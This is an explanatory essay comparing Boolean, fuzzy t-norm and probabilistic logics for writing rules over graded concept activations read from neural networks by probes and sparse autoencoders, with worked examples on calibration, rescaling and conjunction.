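# Which many-valued logic fits reasoning over graded concept activations in neural networks

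## Concept activations and the choice of a logic for them

A concept activation is a number read from a neural network's internal state and meant to measure how strongly a named concept is present in what the network is processing. Interpretability researchers can extract these numbers for many concepts at once, and some write logical rules over them, such as "if this concept and that one are both active, do the following". Classical logic defines "and", "not" and "if" only for statements that are true or false, so it doesn't cover a concept activation of 0.7. Many-valued logics allow further truth values and could handle such activations, but there are several of these logics, and they give different results even in ordinary cases.

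Suppose a language model answers questions from the public, and for one message the concept "medicine" has an activation of 0.7 and "asks for a dose" has an activation of 0.6. The operator has written a rule that, when both concepts hold, steers the model by altering its internal state so that it answers more carefully. Whether the rule should act on this message depends on what "both" means for 0.7 and 0.6, which the network does not determine.

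### Internal states and readouts

A language model passes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. Its internal state for each token at each layer is a vector, a long list of numbers. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, give the vector's usual length as 3,000 to 8,000 numbers for models with seven to eight billion parameters.

A single entry in the list often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore mostly work with the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across all the entries, and that the network adds more or less of this pattern to the state according to how strongly the concept is present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write this "linear representation hypothesis" as an approximate sum:

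h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here h is the internal state, each w is the direction of one concept, and each f is that concept's strength. The hypothesis may not fit everything. Some models represent the days of the week on a circle, where a position takes two numbers rather than one, although Shi and colleagues consider the interpretation of such circles unsettled.

A readout goes the other way, from the internal state to the strength of one concept. The simplest is the linear probe. To build one, a researcher collects texts, labels each by whether it shows the concept, and fits one weight for every entry of the state, plus a constant called the bias. The probe multiplies each entry of a new state by its weight, adds up the products and the bias, and passes the sum s through the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a whole prompt, *Building Production-Ready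 Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages the weighted sum over all tokens before applying the sigmoid.

In an example with the state shortened to three entries, h = (2, 1, −1), the "medicine" probe has weights (0.5, 0.2, 0.35) and a bias of 0. The weighted sum is 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.35 = 0.85, which the sigmoid turns into 0.70. For the same state, a probe for "asks for a dose" with weights (0.1, 0.5, 0.3) and the same bias has a sum of 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.4, which the sigmoid turns into 0.60.

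The other common readout is one unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite internal states as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each unit computes a weighted sum plus a bias and replaces negative results with zero. The SAE rebuilds the state by adding up the units' directions, each multiplied by its unit's value. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many units at once. People must name the units afterwards, usually by looking at the texts that activate them. With the "medicine" weights above and a bias of −0.15, an SAE unit also outputs 0.70, but if the state is doubled to (4, 2, −2), the unit outputs 1.55 while the probe outputs 0.85. An SAE unit has no upper limit, so its values need rescaling before a logic on the range from 0 to 1 can use them.

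For concepts named in advance, probes tend to be better detectors than SAE units. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison across 500 concepts in which probes and other directions fitted to labelled data beat SAE units. SAEs have the advantage of finding concepts nobody thought to list. Neither a probe nor an SAE unit shows that the network uses the concept, since probes can read many properties even from untrained networks with random weights.

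The directions also interfere with one another when a network uses superposition, meaning that it stores more features (the properties that directions stand for) than it has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so a readout for one feature picks up some of the others. Shi and colleagues describe the smallest case, two features stored in a single number, where the first adds 1 and the second subtracts 1. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is right whenever at most one of them is present. When both are present, the number is 0 and the decoder reports neither. If each feature appears independently in one input out of a hundred, this happens only once in ten thousand inputs, but those are the only inputs to which a rule beginning "if both are present" applies.

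### Why anyone writes rules over activations

The oldest use is to describe what individual units respond to. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) takes each unit of an image classifier and searches for the logical formula over human-labelled concepts that best covers the image regions where the unit is highly active. The formula found for one unit was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Another unit, which an earlier method had labelled "bullring", turned out to respond to sports fields in general, except football fields. Allowing up to ten concepts per formula raised the average overlap between formula and unit from 0.059 to 0.099, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so the fit improved but remained loose. Some of the looseness may come from the search. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm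 that provably finds the best formula of a given length and form. Where concepts overlap, 10–40% of the formulas from the older kind of search were worse than the best one.

The second use is monitoring. Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that a detector trained on a broad category such as hate speech will also flag harmless talk about ethnic cultures. They instead train detectors for smaller elements, such as "making a threat", and combine them with rules. Under one rule, against phishing, the system refuses if the model is creating content and that content directs somebody to click, to grant something or to hand over personal information. An operator can change such a rule without retraining the model or the detectors, and an auditor can see which elements triggered it. The "and" in these rules does not require the elements to appear at the same token. An element counts as present if it has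 appeared at any token within a window, which in the experiments typically covers the entire conversation.

Readouts of this kind are already in use. Work by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind informed the deployment of probes against cyber-attack requests in the public versions of Gemini, Google's language model. These are single probes with no logic on top, but one of the tests bears on the choice of a logic. A system that used the probe's result when the score was extreme and passed the middling cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone. The error bars are wide, but the result suggests that a score's distance from the threshold carries information worth keeping.

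The third use is steering, where the outcome of a rule changes the model's internal state. *ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built on SAE units.

In all four of these rule-based works, the activations are converted to yes-or-no values before the rules apply. Rozenfeld and colleagues describe their detector's outputs as probabilities but still reduce them to present or absent. Applying classical logic after a threshold is the established practice, so any argument for a different logic has to rest on the information that the threshold discards.

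### What a logic supplies

A logic specifies a set of truth values, a rule for each connective ("and", "or", "not", "if"), and a consequence relation, which determines which conclusions follow from which premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* uses classical logic as its reference point, where the values are 1 for true and 0 for false. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts the value from 1. A conclusion follows from a set of premises if it is true in every case where all the premises are true.

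One could also define consequence by requiring that the conclusion never have a lower value than the weakest premise. With two truth values, this is equivalent to the classical definition. With more than two, the definitions differ, so anyone specifying a many-valued logic has to choose one. Mathematical fuzzy logic normally keeps the classical wording, so that only complete truth carries over from premises to conclusion. This helps very little with a message whose concept activations are 0.7 and 0.6, because neither premise is completely true. To act on such a message, a rule needs a value for the compound "medicine and asks for a dose", and then a gate, which is the part of the intervention that determines whether, or how strongly, it is applied.

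The candidates differ most in how they determine a compound's value. A logic is truth-functional if the value of a compound depends only on the values of its parts. Classical logic is truth-functional, but probability is not. When a fair coin is tossed, "heads" and "tails" each have probability 1/2. "Heads and tails" has probability 0, while "heads and heads" has probability 1/2, even though the parts of both compounds have the same probabilities. The 2002 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fuzzy Logic* identifies truth-functionality as what separates fuzzy logic from probability theory.

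### Three candidates

In t-norm fuzzy logics, the numbers are degrees of truth. Logicians developed these logics for vague statements such as "this person is old", which can be partly true even when everyone knows the person's exact age. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, the mainstream of the field assumes truth-functionality from the start. A t-norm is any function, such as ordinary multiplication, that extends "and" to the numbers between 0 and 1 in a well-behaved way, and different t-norms give different logics.

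Probabilistic logics treat the activations as degrees of belief. The message either asks for a dose or does not, and 0.6 is the probability that it does, given incomplete information. Probability is not truth-functional, so the two activations alone do not determine the probability that both concepts apply. The person writing the rule has to specify how the concepts depend on each other or accept a range of possible values.

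Thresholding converts each activation to true or false by comparing it with a cut-off, and Boolean logic then operates on the results. The method takes little compute and is easy to audit, but with a cut-off of 0.5, for example, it treats activations of 0.51 and 0.99 as the same.

### The rule at 0.7 and 0.6

If the thresholds for both concepts and for the gate are 0.5, then under Boolean logic "medicine" (0.7) and "asks for a dose" (0.6) are both true, so their conjunction is true and the rule steers the model towards caution. Under the product t-norm, the conjunction has the value 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the gate stays shut and the rule doesn't affect the model's answer. A probabilistic logic also gives 0.42 if the two concepts are independent, but they probably aren't, since people who ask for a dose are mostly asking about a medicine.

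Lowering the gate on the product to 0.4 would make the rule fire on this message, but also on others where Boolean logic does not fire. Suppose a second message scores 0.95 for "medicine" and 0.45 for "asks for a dose". Its product is 0.4275, slightly higher than the first message's, so any gate that lets the first message through also lets the second through. Boolean logic with thresholds at 0.5 fires only on the first. The two logics rank the messages differently, so no gate on the product can make them agree on both. Longer rules make the problem worse because the product shrinks with each added concept. Three concepts at 0.7 each have a product of 0.34 and five have a product of 0.17, while the Boolean rule fires in both cases.

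Which verdict is right depends on what the number means, how errors travel through a formula, and what the rule is for.

If a message about vitamin tablets has an activation of 0.7 for the concept "medicine", that number could be the degree to which the message is about medicine, and a fuzzy logic would then at least have the right subject matter. If 0.7 is instead the probability that a careful reader would answer "yes, this is about medicine", the laws of probability apply, and multiplying two activations gives the probability that both concepts apply only if the concepts are independent. The number could also be a score that rises with the evidence but whose intermediate values have no settled meaning, in which case there is little justification for either calculation.

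No readout is exact, and each logic tolerates an error that changes the outcome under the other. If interference lowers the readout for "asks for a dose" from 0.6 to 0.49, the Boolean rule stops firing, while the product falls from 0.42 to 0.34 and the gate stays shut. If an error instead raises the readout from 0.6 to 0.9, the Boolean rule still fires, but the product rises to 0.63 and the gate opens.

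A description of a unit is good if it matches the unit's behaviour over many inputs, and nobody acts on its value for any single input. A monitor has to flag or pass every message, and its operator counts the false alarms and the misses. In steering, the gate can set the strength of the push as well as turn it on or off, so a value of 0.42 could produce a weaker push towards caution instead of none.

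## What an activation value can stand for

A value of 0.7 for "medicine" could mean at least four things. People seldom say which one they intend, probably because all of them would give similar numbers on many messages. On other messages, the numbers differ.

### Four readings of 0.7

The number could be an intensity, meaning how much of the concept the text contains. Making this exact requires choosing a quantity to measure and setting its maximum. If annotators rate from 0 to 10 how heavily a message deals with medicine, an intensity of 0.7 corresponds to a rating of 7. An intensity is a measurement, like a temperature, and is neither true nor false.

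An activation value could also stand for a degree of truth. For example, the message about vitamin tablets might make the vague statement "this message is about medicine" true to degree 0.7. Degree of truth usually rises with intensity, but the two need not be equal. Messages rated 8 and 10 for intensity may both be plainly about medicine, so the statement is true to degree 1 for each. In fuzzy logic, the function that converts the measured quantity into a degree of truth is called a membership function.

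A degree of belief has to be about a yes-or-no statement, such as "the annotator labelled this message medical". In the lecture slides *Uncertainty Theories, Degrees of Truth and Epistemic States*, Dubois (2011) counts an agent as uncertain about a proposition when the agent does not know its truth value. On this reading, 0.7 is the probability that the statement is true, given the network's internal state. Looking up the label would change this probability to 1 or 0, but no further information would change the degree to which the vitamin message is about medicine.

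An activation value could also be noisy evidence that the concept is present. A metal detector's signal tends to be stronger over metal, but a signal of 0.7 doesn't mean that the ground is 70% metal or that the probability of metal is 70%. To describe the evidence from a concept activation exactly, we need the distribution of activations when the concept is present and the distribution when it is absent. A value of 0.7 may be common in one and rare in the other. We can convert the value to a degree of belief only by combining both distributions with how common the concept is.

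A value of 0.7 can be a degree of truth or a probability. An observer who sees an orange-red ball in full light knows its exact shade, yet "the ball is red" is only partly true, say to degree 0.7. If the ball is in fog and comes from a box that holds only pure red and pure green balls, the observer might give "red" a probability of 0.7. That value will jump to 1 or 0 when the fog lifts, because no ball in the box is 70% red. The difference matters for a gate that sets the strength of a push. A push at 70% strength suits a message that is partly about medicine. But if 0.7 is the probability that a message is a request for a dangerous dose, the same push is too weak if it is one and unnecessary if it isn't.

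Suppose next that the observer cannot measure redness and uses "coloured like a tomato" instead. A crimson ball in full light is completely red but resembles a tomato only to degree 0.7. The 0.7 accurately measures the ball's resemblance to a tomato, but it is only evidence of how red the ball is. Concept activations may often be like this, since a probe for "medicine" can give weight to anything that distinguished the medical texts in its training data, such as hospital vocabulary. SAEs also do not seem to capture typicality as people judge it. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compared human ratings of how typical an item is of its category with the overlap between sets of active SAE units, and found only weak correlations across models, layers and types of SAE. The overlap depends on which units are active, not how strongly, so this result bears only indirectly on the value 0.7.

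A last case is a 2,000-word travel diary that mentions ibuprofen once. The intensity of "medicine" is close to 0, and "this text is about medicine" is almost entirely false. But "this text mentions a medicine" is completely true, and any reader of the diary would be certain of it. A readout averaged over all tokens would be low, while the highest value at any single token would probably be high. We can judge whether either number is wrong only after specifying which statement it stands for.

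### Degrees of truth against degrees of belief

*Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics*, a 2001 paper by Dubois and Henri Prade, traces a long dispute in artificial intelligence to a confusion between degrees of belief and degrees of truth. One disputed point was the law of excluded middle. For the ball in fog, "The ball is red or it is not red" is certain, so its degree of belief is 1. A common fuzzy truth table gives "not red" the value 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and gives "or" the larger of the two values, which is 0.7. That is wrong as a degree of belief, but it is at least defensible as a degree of truth for the orange-red ball, where neither half of the sentence is completely true.

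The two kinds of degree can still appear in one system. In *Fuzzy Logic and Probability* (2013, first presented in 1995), Hájek, Godo and Esteva treat the probability of a statement as the degree of truth of a second statement, that the first is probable. "Probable" is a vague word, like "old", so a probability of 0.7 that the message is medical can make "the message is probably medical" true to degree 0.7. A truth-functional logic cannot use that probability as the degree of truth of "the message is medical" itself, because probability is not truth-functional.

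The resulting logic has two layers. The inner layer contains yes-or-no statements and their probabilities. The outer layer combines statements of the form "this is probable" using the connectives of Łukasiewicz logic, one of the t-norm fuzzy logics. Recent work such as *Probabilistic Abduction in a Fuzzy Logic Framework* (2026) builds on this logic. For the steering rule, the layers separate two conditions that are easy to confuse. The first is "probably medical, and probably a request for a dose". Its "and" belongs to the outer layer, where the Łukasiewicz conjunction gives 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3. The second is "probably both medical and a request for a dose". Here the "and" is in the inner layer, so the value is a joint probability, which can't be calculated from 0.7 and 0.6 alone. An operator who wants to catch requests for doses of medicine presumably means the second condition.

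So if 0.7 is a degree of belief, truth tables can't be used to combine it with other degrees of belief. Philosophers disagree about whether truth tables apply if it is a degree of truth. Dorothy Edgington's *Vagueness by Degrees* (1997) argues that degrees of truth have the structure of probabilities, although they are not beliefs. If a ball is exactly halfway between red and orange, "it is red" and "it is orange" are each true to degree 0.5. "It is red and it is red" should then also be true to degree 0.5, but "it is red and it is orange" seems much less true, perhaps completely false. No truth-functional logic can give the two conjunctions different values, because their parts have the same values. A fuzzy logician can reply that the ball is in a sense a bit of both. That reply is reasonable for colours that shade into each other, but less so for concepts that exclude each other, such as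 "the user is asking for a dose" and "the user is only telling a story".

Some systems keep the two kinds of degree apart by design. *A Neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (Kilicdere, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2026) classifies images at a fine level, such as "maple", and a broad one, such as "tree". For the fine level it uses belief functions, which resemble probabilities but can put weight on "maple or oak" without dividing it between the two. For the broad level it uses membership functions, on the grounds that broad categories have blurred edges. The separation is right in principle, but the broad labels in one of the two datasets are biological classes, such as amphibians, and membership in those is not a matter of degree.

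### From raw activations to the range from 0 to 1

A raw activation is at best an intensity in unknown units, not yet a degree of truth or belief. The SAE unit in the earlier example output 1.55, which cannot be a probability, and the weighted sum inside a probe can be negative.

The simplest way to map activations to the range from 0 to 1 is to divide each one by the largest in a reference collection of texts. If the unit's maximum is 5, an output of 1.55 becomes 0.31. If the collection also includes one strange token with an activation of 50, the same output becomes 0.031. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object to this kind of scaling in an older evaluation method because one outlier puts quite different activations in the same bin. Even without outliers, a scaled value of 1 only means that the activation matches the largest in the collection, so the scale suits intensity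 but does not measure truth or probability.

A sigmoid also guarantees the right range, and a probe has one built in. Applying a sigmoid directly to an SAE unit would count an absent concept as half present, because an inactive unit outputs 0 and the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5. Subtracting a suitable constant first would prevent this.

Even a probe's sigmoid output of 0.7 need not mean a 70% chance that the concept is present. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) trained small readouts for body parts on the internal states of image-recognition networks and used their sigmoid outputs as fuzzy truth values. They measured the largest gap between predicted confidence and observed frequency. The gap averaged 0.146 across concepts for readouts trained with ordinary cross-entropy, and 0.621 for those trained with Dice loss, which rewards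 overlap between the predicted and labelled regions. Both sets of readouts end in a sigmoid, so the difference comes from the training.

Calibration corrects such gaps with fresh labelled data. Suppose 200 messages have a "medicine" activation of about 0.7, and annotators label 110 of them medical. The calibrated value for these messages is 110/200 = 0.55. A common method, isotonic regression, fits all the calibrated values at once, with the constraint that they never decrease as activation increases. *Stories in Space* (2026) applied isotonic regression to linear probes for graded concepts in domains such as emotions and genres, which removed most of the systematic bias in the raw predictions.

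The targets in that work were graded, so the corrected output estimates a graded quantity. With yes-or-no labels, the same procedure yields a probability. The choice of labels therefore largely determines which reading applies. Most probes learn from yes-or-no labels, so their outputs come closest to a degree of belief that the annotator would say yes. This can be hard to distinguish from a degree of truth. If 70 of 100 annotators call the orange-red ball red, a calibrated probe will output about 0.7, which is both the correct probability that the next annotator will call it red and a fair measure of how red it is. With majority-vote labels, the ball would count as red and a good probe would output nearly 1, which would no longer match how red the ball is.

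Schwalbe and colleagues give a further reason to calibrate, arguing that bad calibration violates a basic assumption of fuzzy logic, that a higher value means more truth. This seems too strong. A probe that outputs 0.9 where the frequency is 0.7, and 0.7 where it is 0.55, is badly calibrated but still gets the order right. Bad calibration does prevent comparison between concepts, because 0.7 for "medicine" and 0.6 for "asks for a dose" may then lie on different scales.

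If the activation is noisy evidence, Bayes' rule converts it into a belief. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) does this under the assumption that all concepts are equally common. That assumption can matter more than the activation. Suppose a certain activation occurs in 7% of medical messages and 3% of all others. If half of all messages are medical, the probability that a message with this activation is medical is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.03) = 0.7. If only one message in ten is medical, the same activation gives a probability of (0.1 × 0.07)/(0.1 × 0.07 + 0.9 × 0.03), or about 0.21.

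### What survives a change of scale

An operator may be unable to justify any particular scale and trust only the order of the values. A conjunction is then useful only if its ranking of messages does not depend on the scale. For example, the running message has values 0.7 and 0.6, and the earlier message has 0.95 and 0.45. The function f(x) = 1 − (1 − x)² increases strictly from 0 to 1, so rescaling all the values with it preserves their order. The first message then has 0.91 and 0.84, and the second has 0.9975 and 0.6975.

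| Conjunction | First message, old scale | Second message, old scale | First message, new scale | Second message, new scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.600 | 0.450 | 0.840 | 0.698 |
| Product | 0.420 | 0.428 | 0.764 | 0.696 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.750 | 0.695 |

The minimum ranks the first message higher on both scales. The product and the Łukasiewicz conjunction, which is a + b − 1 or 0 if that is negative, rank the second message higher on the old scale and the first message higher on the new one. The minimum gives the same ranking under any increasing rescaling f. If a is smaller than b, then f(a) is smaller than f(b), so the minimum of f(a) and f(b) is f applied to the minimum of a and b. Because f is increasing, applying it to each message's minimum doesn't change the ranking.

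The proof holds only if f is the same for every concept, and scaling by the maximum does not ensure this. If an outlier doubles the maximum for "medicine" only, the "medicine" values halve. The first message then has values of 0.35 and 0.6, with a minimum of 0.35, and the second has 0.475 and 0.45, with a minimum of 0.45, so their ranking flips. The product is safer here because both products halve and their order stays the same. Using the minimum requires values to be comparable between concepts, which calibration can achieve, while using the product requires ratios within each concept to be meaningful. Boolean logic requires neither, as long as each threshold is rescaled with its concept's values.

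### Whether a higher activation means more of the concept

All of these rescalings assume that a higher activation means more of the same concept, or at least more evidence for it. The most direct support comes from Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*. They trained a special SAE on whole sentences and linked twelve of its units to symptoms of depression and mania, such as guilt and risk-seeking. When the model processed texts about these symptoms, each unit's activation correlated with how intensely the text expressed the symptom. The training labels only recorded whether a symptom was present, so they did not teach this grading. But the correlation does not establish that activation measures intensity. Strongly expressed guilt is also easier to recognise, so activation would also rise if it measured only the degree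 of belief that guilt is present.

Ordinary SAE units, which nobody ties to a concept in advance, show a weaker version of the pattern. Zhang and Wang tested more than 28,000 units from over 600 SAEs. For each unit, one language model wrote a description based on texts with high activations. A second model used the description to order three new texts, one each from the unit's low, middle and high range. It got the order exactly right in about 64% of questions for most units, and in about 62% for the quarter of units that contribute most to the total activation, compared with one in six for random guessing. Activation size is clearly related to the described concept, but more than a third of the orderings were wrong, and the test does not show whether the unit, the description or the judging model was at fault.

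Much of the variation in activation between single tokens looks like noise. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein et al., 2025) compared tokens labelled as belonging to a concept with tokens from samples without it. On one image dataset, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the labelled tokens had activations above the 98th percentile of the others. For most concepts, detection worked best when the threshold admitted only the top 5–10% of activations from labelled tokens. Judging photographs by their single highest token gave an F1 score of 0.83, against 0.67 for the average over tokens. F1 combines misses and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. Some of the overlap may come from the labels, since not every word in a passage labelled joyful is joyful. Still, a middling activation in these readouts is weak evidence that the concept is moderately present. SAE units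 were an exception, performing similarly wherever the threshold was set.

A more serious possibility is that different activation levels of one unit stand for different concepts. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023), a study of image classifiers, extended Mu and Andreas's search for logical formulas. The original search used only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. The extended method clusters all of a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges. For each range, it then finds the formula of up to three concepts that best matches the image regions where the activation falls in that range.

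For some units, the formulas form a sensible series as the activation rises. One unit responded to streets throughout, in increasingly specific settings. But another had "windmill", "closet" and "amusement park" in different ranges. The researchers inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere across their full range. Mu and Andreas had put the share at 31% for the highest activations alone. In the lowest range, 93% of units had formulas such as "black or blue or grey", which the method also produces for untrained networks. A low but non-zero activation in these units therefore doesn't indicate a small amount of whatever the high activations stand for.

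The middle ranges also affect the network's predictions. Masking the activations in any one of the upper four ranges changed between 11.6% and 13.8% of predictions, and masking the lowest range changed 9.7%. La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that their judgement of which concepts are related is subjective. The matches are also loose, averaging an overlap of 0.09 in the highest range, so some apparent changes of concept may be accidents of the search. These are single units of image networks, and interpretability researchers already expect such units to mix concepts.

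Single units of language models show something similar. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) found that a unit's activations for each category of text formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution with its own average. Among the units most active for a category, these distributions overlapped little. One unit in a Llama model responded mainly to technology news. Stories near its average activation were about microchips, while those at the upper end mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet. This comparison shows only three stories at each level, but an intervention test supports the general idea. Changing a unit only when its activation was in the target concept's range did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than switching the unit off entirely (14 points in the Llama model).

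If a concept corresponds to a band in the middle of a unit's range, an activation of 0.7 can be a better sign of it than 0.9. Increasing rescalings and isotonic regression cannot fix this, because they never assign a lower value to a higher activation. The unit would need a membership function that rises and then falls, or a different readout. A linear probe is less prone to this problem because it is trained to combine many entries of the internal state into a sum that rises with the concept, but the sum may not keep rising on texts unlike the training data.

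It is still unclear what the size of an SAE unit's activation stands for, and some researchers avoid the question. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) describes the size as "not a well-understood or highly interpretable" property and by default records only whether a unit is active. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown patterns in data, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. An operator who wants to use the size can test it with fairly little effort by sorting new messages into bands by activation, having people label a sample from each band, and checking that the share of positive labels never falls as the activation rises.

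## Conjunction in t-norm fuzzy logics

Even if an operator has tested the readouts and is willing to treat 0.7 and 0.6 as degrees of truth on a common scale, the steering rule still needs a definition of "and". Engineers who combine neural networks with logical rules often take one from fuzzy logic. *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) surveys 22 such systems. Ten use fuzzy truth values and 13 use probabilities, including one that uses both.

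### Four conditions on "and"

Write a ∗ b for the value of "a and b". The operation ∗ is a t-norm if it meets four conditions for all values between 0 and 1:

- a ∗ b = b ∗ a, so the order of the two concepts makes no difference.
- (a ∗ b) ∗ c = a ∗ (b ∗ c), so a rule with three or more concepts needs no brackets.
- If a rises and b stays the same, a ∗ b does not fall.
- a ∗ 1 = a, so adding a completely true condition changes nothing.

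Under these conditions, a conjunction can never be truer than its least true part. Since b is at most 1, a ∗ b is at most a ∗ 1, which is a. By the same reasoning, a ∗ b is at most b. The minimum of a and b is therefore the largest value any t-norm can give.

Infinitely many operations meet the four conditions, but three are basic: the minimum (also called the Gödel t-norm), the product and the Łukasiewicz t-norm. Hajek (2005) describes every continuous t-norm as "constructed from copies of" these three. To build a new one, a logician divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, puts a shrunken copy of the product or the Łukasiewicz t-norm into some of them, and uses the minimum everywhere else. For example, suppose the interval from 0.5 to 1 holds a copy of the product. The values 0.7 and 0.6 lie 40% and 20% of the way up this interval. Multiplying 40% by 20% gives 8%, so the conjunction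 of 0.7 and 0.6 lies 8% of the way up, at 0.54.

### The matching "or" and two kinds of "not"

Each t-norm ∗ has a matching "or", under which "a or b" is false to the extent that a and b are both false. The value of "a or b" is therefore 1 − ((1 − a) ∗ (1 − b)).

| | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | min(a, b) | ab | max(0, a + b − 1) |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.3 |
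| a or b | max(a, b) | a + b − ab | min(1, a + b) |
| 0.7 or 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 1 |

With a gate at 0.5, the rule steers the model under the Gödel t-norm but not under the product or Łukasiewicz t-norms. A logic with a stricter "and" has a more permissive "or". In Łukasiewicz logic, for example, "medicine or asks for a dose" is completely true even though neither part is.

The formula for "or" uses 1 − a as the negation of a. Schwalbe and colleagues also use this negation in all three logics when they apply them to their readouts for body parts. But a t-norm logic normally defines negation through its implication, so "not a" means "if a, then something completely false". In Łukasiewicz logic, this also gives 1 − a. In Gödel and product logic, it gives 1 if a is exactly 0, and 0 for every other value.

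The two negations can give very different results in practice. Suppose the operator adds "and the message is not fiction" to the rule, and the readout for "fiction" is 0.02. The ordinary negation gives 0.98, while the negation native to Gödel and product logic gives 0 and blocks the rule. A probe's output is never exactly 0, so with the native negation this rule would never fire. An SAE unit does output exact zeros, so for it the native negation means "this unit is inactive", which could be a reasonable condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that logicians can add the ordinary negation, 1 − a, to these logics as an extra connective. Anyone using software for Gödel or product logic should check which "not" it implements.

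### What each "and" assumes about the concepts

The Gödel t-norm gives a conjunction the value of its lowest conjunct. The message in the running example gets 0.6 because "asks for a dose" is at 0.6, and it would still get 0.6 if "medicine" rose from 0.7 to 1.

The product t-norm multiplies the values of the parts. If "medicine" has a value of 0.7 and "asks for a dose" has a value of 0.6, their conjunction has a value of 0.42, which is lower than either. Halving either value halves the result, whatever the other value is.

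Łukasiewicz conjunction adds up how far each condition falls short of complete truth. If "medicine" falls short by 0.3 and "asks for a dose" by 0.4, their conjunction falls short by 0.7, so its truth value is 0.3. However many conditions there are, the conjunction is completely false once their shortfalls total 1 or more.

An engineer can implement the Łukasiewicz conjunction without deliberately choosing it. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) uses an encoding that stores logical rules in a matrix. To evaluate a rule's conditions, the program adds up how far each of the network's outputs falls below 1, caps the sum at 1 and subtracts it from 1. Takemura and Inoue point out that for n conditions this equals the sum of the values minus (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative, which is the Łukasiewicz conjunction.

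They also compare how the three behave when engineers train a network through a rule, adjusting its outputs to move the compound towards a target. The Gödel minimum corrects only the lowest output. With the product, one output close to 0 makes the corrections to all the others very small. The Łukasiewicz conjunction corrects every output, but only while their shortfalls from 1 add up to less than 1. An operator who writes rules over finished readouts doesn't train the network, but the same slopes determine how far the compound moves when a readout changes. If "medicine" rises from 0.7 to 0.8 while the other readout stays at 0.6, the Gödel value stays at 0.6, the product rises from 0.42 to 0.48, and the Łukasiewicz value rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

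One attempt to justify one of these functions as correct, rather than just convenient, is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls voting semantics. It takes the degree of truth of a statement to be the share of people who accept it. Suppose seven of ten annotators accept that the message is about medicine and six accept that it asks for a dose. Without further assumptions, the shares behave like probabilities, so no function of the two shares gives the share who accept both. But if each annotator has a fixed level of scepticism that applies to every statement, the six who accept "asks for a dose" are all among the seven who accept "medicine". Six people then accept both, so the minimum is the right function.

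The assumption seems doubtful for concepts like these, because a pharmacist might be strict about what counts as medicine and relaxed about what counts as asking for a dose. It is more plausible when the disagreement comes from one general attitude, for instance if some annotators say "yes" to anything remotely relevant.

### Long conjunctions

The choice of t-norm matters more as rules get longer. The table gives the value of a conjunction of ten concepts that all have the same activation.

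| Activation of each concept | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0 |

Under the Łukasiewicz t-norm, shortfalls from 1 add up. Ten concepts at 0.95 fall short by a total of 0.5, and ten at 0.9 by a total of 1, so a message that meets ten conditions almost completely can get the same value, 0, as a message that meets none of them. The product of such activations stays above 0 however long the rule is. To pass a gate at 0.5, ten equally active concepts would need activations of at least 0.5 under Gödel, about 0.93 under the product and 0.95 under Łukasiewicz. Few readouts are accurate enough to distinguish 0.93 from 0.95.

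Logicians had good reason to want this decay, because it gives them an answer to the sorites paradox. The paradox starts from two plausible claims, that 10¹⁰⁰ is a huge number and that if n is huge then so is n − 1. Applying the second claim 10¹⁰⁰ times leads to the conclusion that 0 is a huge number. Fuzzy logicians reply that each step is only almost true, say to degree 1 − ε for some tiny ε, and that the guaranteed truth of the conclusion falls as the steps accumulate. This reply needs a conjunction that can be less true than its weakest part. The minimum doesn't work, because a chain of any length would stay at 1 − ε.

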